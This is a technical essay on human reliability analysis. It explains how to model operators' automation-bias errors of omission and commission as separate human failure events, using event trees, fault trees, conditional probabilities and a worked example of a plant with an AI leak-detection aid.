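# Modelling automation-bias errors of omission and commission as separate human failure events

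## Human failure events, event trees and automation bias

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a hazardous system, such as a chemical plant, a reactor or an aircraft, will have an accident, and how the accident could happen. An analyst lists the disturbances that can start an accident, works out what can follow from each, and assigns a probability to every step. Because people run these systems, the analyst also has to estimate how often people fail. This part is called human reliability analysis.

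Many operators now work with an aid, meaning an AI or other automated system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person decides. People who rely too heavily on an aid can act on its wrong advice or miss an event that it did not flag. Psychologists group both errors under automation bias. A risk model should represent them separately because they arise in different circumstances and can lead to different accidents. Analysts usually do this with event trees and fault trees.

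### Event trees

An initiating event is a disturbance, such as a pipe breaking, a pump stopping or the power failing, that upsets normal operation and calls for a response. An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event and splits wherever a later safeguard can work or fail. Each complete route through the diagram is a sequence, which leads to a good or bad end state.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian reactors, but NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) explains the event tree with a parachute jump. The jump from the aircraft is the initiating event. The main parachute then opens or fails. If it opens, the jumper floats to the ground and that branch stops, since the reserve parachute no longer matters. If the main parachute fails, the path runs on to a second split, where the reserve opens or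 fails. The finished tree has three branches:

- the main parachute opens and the jumper lands safely
- the main parachute fails, the reserve opens and the jumper lands safely
- both parachutes fail and the jumper dies

A branch probability is the chance of taking a particular turn at a split. To find how often a sequence happens, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the branch probabilities along the path. Write f for the number of jumps per year, P(M) for the probability that the main parachute fails, and P(R | M) for the probability that the reserve fails given that the main one has failed (the upright bar reads "given that"). The expected number of deaths per year is then

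f × P(M) × P(R | M).

With invented figures of 10,000 jumps a year, one main-parachute failure per 1,000 jumps and one reserve failure per 100 main failures, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

The condition in P(R | M) matters a great deal. Suppose reserve parachutes fail only once in 1,000 trials on a test rig, where each reserve is in good order and opens into clear air. A jumper who needs the reserve is already falling fast, has little time left, and may have a tangled main parachute overhead. Perhaps the same careless person packed both. An analyst who used the test-rig figure would predict one death in a hundred years and be wrong by a factor of ten. The NRC defines a conditional probability as the probability of an event given that a prior event has occurred. Every branch probability in an event tree is conditional on the initiating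 event and on everything that has happened since along the same path. Two splits with the same label on different paths can therefore need different numbers.

### Fault trees and gates

The event tree shows that the reserve may fail, but not why. A fault tree works backwards from one failure through the combinations of causes that could produce it. The two diagrams join at a top event. NRC's *Top event* entry explains that the headings across the top of an event tree are also the starting points of fault trees. "Reserve fails" can therefore be both a split in the event tree and the top of a fault tree, which the analyst uses to calculate the probability of that split.

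Gates in a fault tree show how causes combine. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the causes under it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Suppose a jumper can release the reserve parachute by pulling a rip cord, and an automatic device will release it if the jumper does not. The reserve stays in its pack only if the rip cord and the device both fail, so those two causes go under an AND gate. The reserve fails if it stays in its pack or comes out tangled, so those two causes go under an OR gate.

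The arithmetic follows from the logic. For an AND gate with causes A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

This shrinks to P(A) × P(B) only when the failure of A leaves the chance of B unchanged. For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When both causes are rare the last term is usually tiny, and analysts often just add the first two.

A basic event is the point where the analyst stops dividing causes into further causes, usually because data exist at that level. The automatic device might fail because of a dead battery, and the battery might be dead because of a missed inspection, but an analyst with a good failure record for the whole device doesn't need to model its battery. According to NRC, the two typical types of basic event are unavailable equipment and human errors.

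### Human failure events

A human failure event is an event in a risk model in which a person's action or inaction causes a function to fail. The human error probability is the probability of that event under stated conditions. The function links the person's behaviour to the rest of the model. An operator who closes the wrong valve, notices and reopens it before the pressure drops has made an error, but no function has failed. Analysts call this recovery, which means a later check or correction that stops an error from causing harm.

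The NRC treats "human failure event" as a synonym that has replaced "human error" in risk assessment, but Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, argue that the two terms are related but not interchangeable. They trace the difference to the history of the field. The early nuclear method THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) dealt with errors at the level of single tasks and defined an error as an "out-of-tolerance action". Some twenty years later, researchers coined "human failure event" to connect the psychology of a mistake to its effect on the plant. In one example from Paglioni and colleagues, an operator's wrong mental picture of the situation is the human error, and the wrong diagnosis that follows from it is the human failure event.

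The distinction between errors and failed functions is worth keeping in work on automated aids, because a person can make an error without causing a function to fail. Psychologists count errors in their experiments, while risk analysts count failed functions in their models.

Methods of human reliability analysis also differ on how large a human failure event should be. Some define it as one failed task, others as the failure of a whole objective. Paglioni and colleagues point to a series of studies that compared thirteen methods. The organisers had to fix the human failure events in advance so that the teams' results could be compared, and the teams still produced inconsistent probabilities. Paglioni and colleagues propose defining the event as the failed state of an overarching objective. By that definition, "the operator misreads a gauge" is too small, and "the operator does not isolate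 the leak in time" is about right.

### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation bias* (1998), they and their colleagues applied the term to omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot could compare the altimeter with the flight plan, but it is easier to assume that the computer would have raised an alarm.

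Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this work, defines the two errors separately. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because an aid failed to detect it. A writer who trusts a spell-checker and sends out a letter with "form" in place of "from" has made one: the program underlined nothing, so the writer did not reread. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or in spite of other information that contradicts it. A driver who turns into a one-way street because the satnav gave the instruction, past a no-entry sign, has made one of those. (Risk analysts had their own, older use of "omission" and "commission", and it does not line up with this one.)

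To test whether omission errors came from the aid or from ordinary inattention, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half worked with an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and half worked without one. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. So an aid can make people worse at catching the events it misses. The aid did help with other events, and over all 100, students with it gave about 89 correct responses, compared with about 84 for students without it. The scoring matters for risk analysis because any response to an event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it. The miss counts therefore measure whether students noticed events, not whether they then did the right thing.

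The aid also gave six wrong directives, each of which the students could have checked against gauges or a map that were always accurate. On average, they followed 3.92 of them. This figure could not be compared with the other group's, because that group had no aid to follow. The resulting action can be compared, however, because people without an aid can also take it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study by Mosier and co-workers in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, and a quarter of those using a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine.

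A second experiment gives a reason to model the two errors separately. Skitka gave some students ordinary instructions and taught others explicitly about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The teaching cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but made no difference to omission errors. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. A single probability for "over-reliance" could not represent a remedy that reduces only one of the errors. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

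Automation bias originally covered both omission and commission errors, but some later definitions fit only commission errors well. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This doesn't describe omission errors well, because an aid that fails to detect a problem makes no recommendation.

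The concept of automation bias is also too narrow for risk analysis. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was available to the person, and they exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload. By this definition, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if there was no contrary evidence. These limits are sensible for judging the pilot, but the aircraft goes off course whether or not the pilot was biased, so a model that included only biased pilots would undercount how often this happens. Automation bias is best treated as one possible cause of a human failure event, with the event itself defined by what the operator did or failed to do and which function was lost.

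### A leak-detection example

In an example process plant, hot, flammable oil carries heat away from a chemical reactor. Valves divide the pipework into sections, so an operator in the control room can isolate one section and leave the rest running. An AI aid monitors the pressure, flow and sound readings for signs of a leak. When it detects one, it alerts the operator and recommends which section to isolate. The operator can see the pressure and flow readings on a separate display, and no valve closes until the operator gives the command.

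If a leak goes unnoticed, oil spreads until something ignites it. But shutting valves to isolate a healthy section is also dangerous, because the reactor can lose cooling and overheat. The operator therefore cannot stay safe by obeying every alert.

Over-reliance on the aid can contribute to either accident. In a commission event, the operator acts on wrong advice from the aid, for instance by isolating a sound section, and the plant loses cooling. In an omission event, the operator misses a leak that needed action because the aid did not flag it, and the plant loses the means of stopping the leak. Both are human failure events because each leads to the loss of a plant function.

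The labels do not fully define the events. The aid may recommend an isolation when nothing is leaking, or it may name the wrong section while another is leaking, and it is not obvious that one event should cover both. An operator with no aid would also miss some leaks, so the analyst has to decide which misses the omission event includes. Standard guidance does not settle these questions. NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), a general method for human reliability analysis, lists the treatment of errors of commission among the areas that need further research. An analyst modelling this plant has to decide which events belong in the trees and what must already have happened for each probability to apply, and then test how much the estimated risk changes with those choices.

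## Sorting the operator's responses into failure events

An analyst can find the events that belong in the model by listing the possible combinations of plant state, aid output and operator response. The table does this for two sections of the oil pipework, A and B, where any leak is in A. It shows the operator's final response, after the last chance of recovery, so the plant loses a function in every failure listed.

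| True state | Aid's output | Operator's response | Outcome | Type of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in A | Correct: isolate A | Isolates A | Success | – |
| Leak in A | Correct: isolate A | Does nothing | Failure | Neither: overrides correct advice |
| Leak in A | Correct: isolate A | Isolates B | Failure | Neither: operator's own wrong action |
| Leak in A | Silent | Isolates A | Success | – |
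| Leak in A | Silent | Does nothing | Failure | **Omission event** |
| Leak in A | Silent | Isolates B | Failure | Neither: operator's own wrong diagnosis |
| Leak in A | Misdirected: isolate B | Isolates A | Success | – |
| Leak in A | Misdirected: isolate B | Isolates B | Failure | **Commission event** |
| Leak in A | Misdirected: isolate B | Does nothing | Failure | Neither: rejects wrong advice but leaves the leak |
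| No leak | No alert (correct) | Does nothing | Success | – |
| No leak | No alert (correct) | Isolates B | Failure | Neither: operator's own false alarm |
| No leak | False advice: isolate B | Does nothing | Success | – |
| No leak | False advice: isolate B | Isolates B | Failure | **Commission event** |

Eight of the thirteen combinations end in failure. Two of these are commission events and one is an omission event. The other five are neither, but they can still lead to an accident, so the analyst needs to model them as separate events or give a reason for leaving them out. When an operator overrides correct advice, for example, the oil keeps leaking as it would if the aid had been silent. That operator relied on the aid too little, perhaps after a run of false alarms.

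An operator who rejects misdirected advice and then does nothing has judged the advice correctly, but section A is still leaking. This is not an omission event, because the aid raised an alert. The alert named the wrong section, but it gave the operator a reason to look at the displays, so the chance of finding the leak is probably different than if the aid had raised no alert.

The omission event covers every case in which the aid is silent and the operator takes no action, whatever the reason. Some of these operators never looked at the pressure display. Others saw the pressure fall but dismissed it because there was no alert. Some would have missed the leak even without the aid. The commission event likewise includes operators who would have isolated B without any advice.

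### Assigning mixed cases to one event

Some cases seem to fit two labels, and an analyst who enters them under both will count the same accident twice. Asking two questions in order avoids this:

1. Did the operator follow a wrong recommendation from the aid? If so, the failure is a commission event, whatever else the operator left undone as a result.
2. If not, did the operator take no action in time on a real event, while the aid raised no alert or raised one too late to use? If so, the failure is an omission event.

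If the answer to both questions is no, the failure is neither kind of automation-bias error, and the analyst names it after what happened, for example "operator overrides correct alert".

An operator who isolates B on the aid's advice while A is leaking has taken a wrong action and missed a real event. Ordinary slips can follow the same pattern. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC staff's method for calculating human error probabilities. The NRC guidance for this method gives the example of an operator who switches off the wrong one of two neighbouring pumps. Leaving the intended pump running is an omission, and stopping the other is a commission. Under the guidance, analysts consider the two separately and model the commission explicitly only if it changes the course of the accident,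 not if it merely gives the operator more work.

Isolating B changes the course of the accident because the reactor may lose cooling, but the operator made only one decision. Suppose the aid names the wrong section in 10 of 1,000 leaks and operators follow it in 4 of those 10. An analyst who records each failure as both a commission event and an omission event will count 8 failures instead of 4. Under the two questions, all 4 are commission events. The description of the event then has to include both the loss of cooling through B and the continuing leak in A.

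If an aid displays an explicit all clear, such as "no leak detected", during a leak and the operator does nothing, this is an omission event. The aid has still not flagged the leak, and adding "no action needed" to the message does not change the classification. Operators can also read silence as an all clear. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, points out that people treat an automated system's silence as information even when it reflects only the limits of what the system can detect. An explicit message may be more persuasive than silence, so the analyst might give the event a different probability, but it is the same event. It becomes a commission event if the aid also recommends a change to the plant, such as reopening a valve, and the operator makes it.

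**A late alert.** Whether an alert is too late depends on how long the operator needs. The NRC guidance measures the time from the start of the event until action no longer helps, and subtracts the delay before the operator receives and acknowledges the cue. What remains is the time available. The time required is the time to detect, understand and decide, plus the time to carry out the action. An alert is useful only if

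time available ≥ time required.

Suppose isolating a leak helps only in the first 20 minutes, and the operator needs 5 minutes to confirm the leak and close the valves. An alert at minute 12 leaves 8 minutes, which is enough, so the aid has given correct advice. An alert at minute 17 leaves only 3 minutes, which is too short. The operator could have isolated the leak in time only by finding it without the aid, just as if the aid had stayed silent, so a miss is an omission event.

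These times vary in practice, and an alert at minute 14 would sometimes be early enough and sometimes not. IDHEAS-ECA has a way to handle this. It uses one probability, P_t, for running out of time and another, P_c, for failures of thinking and acting, and combines them as

human error probability = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

An analyst can therefore set the cut-off at 15 minutes, count earlier alerts as correct, and include the tight timing in P_t for the event "operator does not respond to a correct alert".

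**An AI summary that leaves out a fact.** At a shift change, the aid might give the incoming operator a summary that leaves out a slow fall in pressure in A. If the operator reads it and takes no action, this is an omission event. The aid might also recommend isolating B for maintenance without mentioning that B is carrying most of the cooling flow. An operator who follows that recommendation causes a commission event. Stein, who writes about people reviewing nuclear safety documents, discusses incomplete summaries only under omission. That fits a reader who overlooks a problem, but not one who acts on a recommendation that the missing fact would have ruled out.

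### Two meanings of omission and commission

Reliability analysts name an error by what the operator did or failed to do, whether or not an automated aid was involved. In *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis*, Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues (1995) reviewed nuclear risk assessments and found that most of the modelled errors were omissions, such as skipping a step in a procedure or failing to start a safety function. They used "error of commission" for actions that start an accident or make it harder to recover from, such as shutting off a safety system.

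Automation-bias researchers classify errors by what the aid did. In Skitka's definitions, for example, an omission error occurs when the aid has given no alert, and a commission error occurs when it has given wrong advice.

The two vocabularies agree when the aid is silent and the operator does nothing. They disagree in other cases:

| What happens | Reliability analysts | Automation-bias researchers |
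|---|---|---|
| Operator ignores a correct alert | Omission | Neither |
| Operator isolates the wrong section without advice | Commission | Neither |
| Aid reports a leak but recommends waiting, and the operator waits | Omission | Commission |

An analyst who takes a probability for "errors of omission" from a nuclear handbook may be using a figure for skipped steps, which has little to do with missing a problem because the aid gave no alert. Here, "omission event" and "commission event" have their automation-bias meanings, so an operator who waits because the aid advised it has caused a commission event.

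The reliability analysts' own pair of terms has also drawn criticism. Hollnagel (2000), in *Looking for errors of omission and commission*, called it an artefact of the event tree and made four objections:

- The terms do not separate how an error appears from what caused it.
- They refer to classes of incorrect actions, not to specific ones.
- There is no unique way to classify an event with them.
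- The errors that are not omissions are too varied to form one category.

Hollnagel proposed using error modes instead, which are the particular ways an action can go wrong, such as acting too late or on the wrong object. In a simulator experiment, a system for predicting these modes was right 68% of the time. Hollnagel accepted that the problem of assigning probabilities remained.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, published the same year (2000), gives a partial answer, though not as a reply to Hollnagel. Its foreword defines the terms by their effect on the plant. (Probabilistic safety assessment, or PSA, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment.) An error of commission makes a component, system or function unavailable. An error of omission is a lack of action, which leaves the plant as it was. Barriere and colleagues had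 earlier also used "error of commission" to mean an effect on hardware, and thought the model should include only actions that degraded safety functions or other risk-relevant equipment.

The definition no longer refers to causes, which answers the objection about them. It also reduces the variety of errors to consider, because most of the countless wrong things an operator could do would harm nothing important. The field went on using the category. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, surveyed new methods for identifying such errors and defined them as inappropriate actions under abnormal operating conditions.

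Hollnagel's point about classification also applies to the agency's definition, under which switching off the wrong pump is both an omission and a commission. An analyst has to choose a rule for such cases. They deserve attention because, according to the agency's foreword, the most significant errors of commission include those in which the operator fails to perform one function and disables equipment needed for another. An operator who follows misdirected advice can do both.

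The objection about variety is weaker when the operator is following an aid. If a leak-detection aid can recommend isolating any of six sections, it can prompt at most six different wrong isolations, and the analyst can name and examine each one. This approach works less well for a chatbot that gives free-text advice, because nobody can list everything it might recommend.

### Automation bias as an event, a failure mode or an influence

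Automation bias can enter a risk model as a human failure event, a failure mode or an influence. The human failure event might be "operator isolates B on wrong advice and the reactor loses cooling". A failure mode describes how the person's thinking or action went wrong within that event, such as accepting the advice without checking the flow display. An influence is a condition that makes the failure more or less likely. If the aid has been right for two years, for example, the operator may have stopped checking.

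The Nuclear AI Wiki, an online reference on AI in nuclear control rooms, shows how easily these can mix. It draws on six 2026 reports by Michael Hildebrandt of the research institute IFE. On one page, following incorrect AI advice is listed as a human failure event and labelled automation bias. The *IDHEAS-ECA* page treats automation bias as a failure mode in decision-making, while the *PSA Integration* page treats it as an influence on the probability. According to the *ATHEANA* page, named after another method of human reliability analysis, wrong AI advice can be an "error-forcing context", a situation that makes the wrong action look right.

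Part of the reason is that the methods differ. The wiki's summary of Hildebrandt's *Report 5*, on human reliability analysis, adapts three of them to AI. SPAR-H adjusts a basic error probability with multipliers, so AI reliability and the operator's trust become extra multipliers. IDHEAS-ECA works with failure modes, so automation bias becomes one. ATHEANA looks for dangerous situations, so wrong advice becomes part of the situation.

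Any of these choices can work, but combining several can count the same effect more than once. Suppose operators in an experiment follow wrong advice 40% of the time. Automation bias has already contributed to that figure, so an analyst who doubles it "to allow for automation bias" counts the bias twice and gets 80%, which the experiment does not support. The NRC guidance for IDHEAS-ECA warns that a careless choice of failure modes and influences can double count the effect of a situation.

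The wiki's placement of automation bias also leaves out errors of omission. IDHEAS-ECA divides human performance into detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The wiki puts automation bias under decision-making, where the operator follows wrong advice. Under detection it lists alert fatigue, in which an operator ignores a genuine alert after too many unhelpful ones. Neither entry covers an operator who misses a problem because the aid gave no alert. This is a detection failure, so the analyst needs a separate failure mode for it under detection.

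The wiki gives the wrong report number for IDHEAS-ECA. The correct number is NUREG-2256. The wiki cites NUREG-2199, a separate method that Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) developed in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* for control-room crews responding to internal disturbances while a reactor is producing power.

### Starting from equipment or from tasks

The table of responses can only include combinations that the analyst has thought of. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, compare two ways of finding human failure events. In the top-down approach, which is usual in the nuclear industry, analysts start with the equipment failures in the risk model and identify those a person could cause. In the bottom-up approach, which Boring and Joe say is more common in the petroleum industry, analysts start with the person's tasks, look for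 possible errors in each, and then work out which errors affect safety. Ideally both approaches would produce the same list, but the two lists may only overlap.

The top-down approach tends to miss errors of commission. Analysts often look for errors by going through the operating procedures and asking which steps someone could get wrong. They can fairly easily imagine an operator skipping a listed step, but it is much harder to think of every extra action an operator might take.

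In the example plant, a top-down analyst who starts with "leak not isolated" will soon reach "operator does not isolate the leak". That single event combines silent aids, ignored alerts and misdirected advice. If the same analyst starts with "reactor loses cooling", they will think of broken pumps and stuck valves, but may not consider that an operator would shut off a healthy section, because no procedure calls for it.

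A bottom-up analyst goes through everything the aid can display and asks what an operator might do in response, as in the table. This also turns up errors that don't matter, such as wasting a minute on a false alert. The analyst can remove those with a top-down check of which function would be lost through each error. Boring and Joe recommend combining the two approaches and repeating the process until the list is complete, but they concede that existing bottom-up methods don't deal adequately with errors of commission.

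Both approaches can miss latent errors, whose effects stay hidden until something else goes wrong. An engineer might set the aid's alarm threshold too high, and nobody would notice until the aid stayed silent during a leak months later. Boring and Joe cite a review of nuclear incidents in which latent errors appeared four times as often as errors with immediate effects. The engineer's mistake is one reason the aid may be silent, so it should not go into the omission event, which covers what the operator does once the aid is silent.

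### Three proposed events for AI advice

The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* page proposes three new human failure events for operators who work with AI:

- **Follow incorrect AI:** the operator acts on a wrong recommendation.
- **Override correct AI:** the operator rejects correct advice.
- **Fail to detect hallucination:** the operator accepts information that the AI has made up.

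Following incorrect AI advice is the same as the commission event. Overriding correct AI advice is one of the "neither" rows in the table. It is a useful event to include, although risk models already cover operators who don't respond to a valid alarm.

Failing to detect a hallucination is more of a problem because it overlaps with following incorrect AI advice. Suppose the aid invents a pressure drop in B and recommends isolating B. An operator who believes this and closes the valves has done both. If operators follow 100 wrong recommendations and 30 of those rest on invented facts, a model with both events will count 130 failures instead of 100.

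Subtracting the overlap would not solve the problem, because accepting made-up information doesn't always lead to the same result. If the aid invents a normal pressure reading for A during a leak, the operator may do nothing, which is an omission event. If the aid correctly recommends isolating A but invents a detail about the pipe's age, the operator isolates A and the plant loses nothing. A hallucination is therefore a possible cause of wrong output, and failing to spot one is a failure mode that can occur within either event. The wiki's *NUREG-1792* page avoids the overlap by listing only the other two proposed events.

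None of the three covers a silent aid, even though the wiki's page on automation bias describes operators who assume that no alert means no problem. The wiki's event tree has the same gap. Its four branches at each decision depend on whether the AI is correct or incorrect and whether the operator follows or overrides it, but a silent aid gives the operator nothing to follow or override.

The tree also treats every override of incorrect advice as a success. This is right for false advice, because no action was needed, but an operator who rejects misdirected advice still has to find the real leak. A model built on these four branches would leave out many of the leaks that operators fail to isolate.

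### One event or two

An analyst could avoid much of this sorting by using a single event, "operator relies too heavily on the aid". The main attraction is that it needs less data. According to the Nuclear AI Wiki, there are no measured error rates for operators working with language-model advice in nuclear plants. A single event leaves the analyst with one unknown probability instead of two. A smaller model is also easier to check.

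Dividing human failures more finely can make the results worse. Boring and Joe describe a European benchmark study from the 1980s in which several teams estimated the probability of the same human failure event. The teams that broke it into smaller pieces tended to get lower probabilities. Some were unrealistically low because the teams had not properly allowed for dependence, where the failure of one element changes the probability that another fails. The NRC guidance for IDHEAS-ECA similarly recommends that analysts start with the whole event as one task and divide it only where different conditions affect different parts.

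But Boring and Joe suggest that analysts group subtasks only if they are logically related, they involve the same task, people and equipment, and grouping them doesn't hide dependence. They also cite an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard that allows grouping when the activities have a similar impact.

Commission and omission events in the example plant don't meet these conditions. The same operator is involved in both, but judging a recommendation is a different task from watching the displays for a leak. The effects also differ, since a commission event can leave the reactor without cooling and an omission event lets oil keep spreading. In Skitka's experiments, training also reduced one type of error but not the other.

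The single event also has a more basic fault. A human failure event must involve the loss of a plant function, and "relies too heavily on the aid" does not specify which function is lost, so the analyst wouldn't know which accident it should lead to.

A single event is reasonable for a first, rough analysis. The analyst can assign a deliberately high probability of over-reliance to both accidents, and if the risk is still negligible, the analysis can stop there. A single event can also work when both errors have the same consequence. For example, an aid that monitors one cooling pump might wrongly advise the operator to stop the pump, or it might fail to report that the pump has stopped on its own. Either way the plant loses that pump, so the analyst could put both errors under one event, as long as the probability accounts for how often each situation arises.

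The leak-detection example needs at least two events. The commission event also needs two versions, because following false advice causes only a loss of cooling, while following misdirected advice can cause that loss and leave the leak open.

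## Stating what each event is conditioned on

A human error probability means little until the analyst has stated the circumstances in which it applies. In the example plant, the omission event and the two versions of the commission event need three conditional probabilities:

- p_O = P(operator takes no action in time | leak in A, silent aid, C)
- p_F = P(operator isolates B as advised | no leak, false advice, C)
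- p_M = P(operator isolates B as advised | leak in A, misdirected advice, C)

C stands for the other circumstances, such as the time available and which displays are working. "In time" means while isolating the leak would still help. An aid whose alert comes too late to use also counts as silent. "As advised" means only that the action matches the advice, even if the operator would have isolated B anyway.

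None of these probabilities includes the chance that the aid goes wrong. Suppose the aid is silent in 90 of 1,000 leaks, and operators take no action in 36 of those 90. Then p_O is 36/90, or 0.40, and the probability per leak that the aid is silent and operators take no action is 0.09 × 0.40 = 0.036. If an analyst enters 0.036 as p_O in a model that already multiplies by 0.09, the result is about 0.003, roughly one-eleventh of the correct value.

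Published automation bias rates are not always conditioned on the advice being wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, participants replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. A commission probability would be higher because its denominator includes only cases with wrong advice.

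One minus p_O is not the probability of success, because it includes operators with a silent aid who isolate B by mistake and leave A leaking. Similarly, one minus p_M includes operators who reject the misdirected advice and then do nothing.

### The conditions to record

The size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An error rate from one setting may therefore be wrong for another, so the analyst needs a list of conditions on which to compare the two settings.

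Each event is conditioned first on the true state of the plant, because the same response can be right in one state and wrong in another, even though the operator doesn't know which state the plant is in. If operators follow all 95 correct recommendations and 2 of 5 wrong ones, they follow 97% of all recommendations but only 40% of the wrong ones. An analyst who ignores the true state may use 97% instead of 40% as the probability of the commission event.

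Leaving the aid's output out of the condition would mix leaks that the aid flagged with leaks that it missed. The condition also needs to state how the aid failed. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) point out that software for marking suspicious areas on breast X-rays can miss a cancer by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. In the plant, these failures correspond to a silent aid and misdirected advice, which need separate probabilities.

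The analyst should also record whether the operator believes the aid is working. If the aid's screen is blank or shows a fault message, the operator has a reason to watch the pressure display, and the chance of a miss is probably closer to the manual one. Counting these known outages as silent-aid cases would make p_O too low. A warning such as "sensor data incomplete" beside a recommendation might lower p_F, so a rate from an aid that displays such warnings may be too low for one that doesn't.

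What the operator can do is limited by the evidence available apart from the aid. Xing and colleagues' 2017 method for control-room crews sets the human error probability to 1.0 if the required instruments are unavailable, unless the crew has alternative cues. If the aid is silent and the pressure and flow displays have failed, p_O is therefore 1. Skitka's students had gauges that were always accurate, so their error rates would be too low for a plant whose display reads from the same faulty sensor as the aid.

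A working display also helps only if the operator is free to look at it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to periods when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. The record should therefore include the operator's other tasks. An error probability taken from people with no other tasks could be much too low for a busy control room.

If the time available is shorter than the time required, Xing and colleagues again set the probability to 1.0. Time pressure can affect performance even when there is enough time, and they treat this effect separately from the chance of running out. Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. But the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging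 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. An analyst who leaves out time could miss this effect if the loss of a function depends on the size of the error.

Earlier events on the path include the initiating event and the successes and failures of equipment and people since then. If a cooling pump has already stopped when the aid wrongly recommends isolating B, the operator may be busier and more willing to believe that something else is wrong, and losing B will do more damage. Without conditioning on earlier events, the analyst would use the same probability for this path and for a quiet night when everything else is working.

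The last condition is the operator's experience with the aid. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined wrong advice and missing advice at the first failure after an aid had repeatedly worked correctly. A rate from a first failure may not apply to the tenth, because by then operators may have learned where the aid goes wrong. Experience with the aid is also different from general experience of the job. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years in the profession relied less on the AI, but that doesn't show how a veteran operator responds after two years of correct alerts.

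Analysts can record all these conditions without creating a new event for every combination. The NRC's general method allows them to define distinct human failure events where the differences are large enough to warrant it, or to keep one event and treat the differences as uncertainty in its probability. If operators handle false advice in much the same way by day and by night, one event with a somewhat wider uncertainty range is enough. If a stopped pump doubles p_F, that condition probably needs its own event. Xing and colleagues note that the probabilities in a risk model normally represent an average over crews, times of day and other conditions. A condition that the analyst leaves out becomes part of that average, which is safe only if the people in the source data encountered it about as often as the plant's operators will.

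### Combining the probabilities

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, showed how such conditional probabilities combine. In their case study, a reader examines breast X-rays using marking software and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They first considered a model in which the reader and the software search each image separately, so that a feature goes unexamined only if both miss it. They judged this model unsuitable, partly because readers may search differently with the software.

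Their second model makes no assumption about how the aid affects the person. Write Hf for "human fails", Ms for "machine succeeds" and Mf for "machine fails". Every human failure happens either when the machine succeeds or when it fails, and never both, so

P(Hf) = P(Hf and Ms) + P(Hf and Mf).

The rule for AND gates turns each term into a product:

P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf | Mf) × P(Mf).

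Strigini and colleagues apply this only to patients who have cancer, so a failure always means a missed cancer. In the plant, it applies only to leaks, and Hf means the operator doesn't isolate the leak in time. The machine's failures must include both silence and misdirected advice. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 leaks.

| Aid's output | Leaks | Leaks not isolated in time | Probability of human failure |
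|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 18 | 0.02 |
| Silent | 90 | 36 | 0.40 |
| Misdirected | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 0.059 |

The aid fails in 100 leaks, and the operator fails in 41 of those. The equation gives 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.059, which matches the last row. If all 36 operators who failed in the silent row did nothing, p_O is 0.40. In the misdirected row, four operators followed the advice and one rejected it but did nothing, so p_M is also 0.40. The 18 failures after correct advice belong to neither event but count towards the 59 failures in total.

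False advice needs a matching equation for times when nothing is leaking. Strigini and colleagues say that identical equations describe false alarms, but they leave them out for reasons of space. When there is no leak, the aid succeeds by raising no alert and fails by giving false advice. For an aid whose false advice is always to isolate B, the equation is

P(isolates B | no leak) = P(isolates B | no leak, no alert) × P(no alert | no leak) + p_F × P(false advice | no leak).

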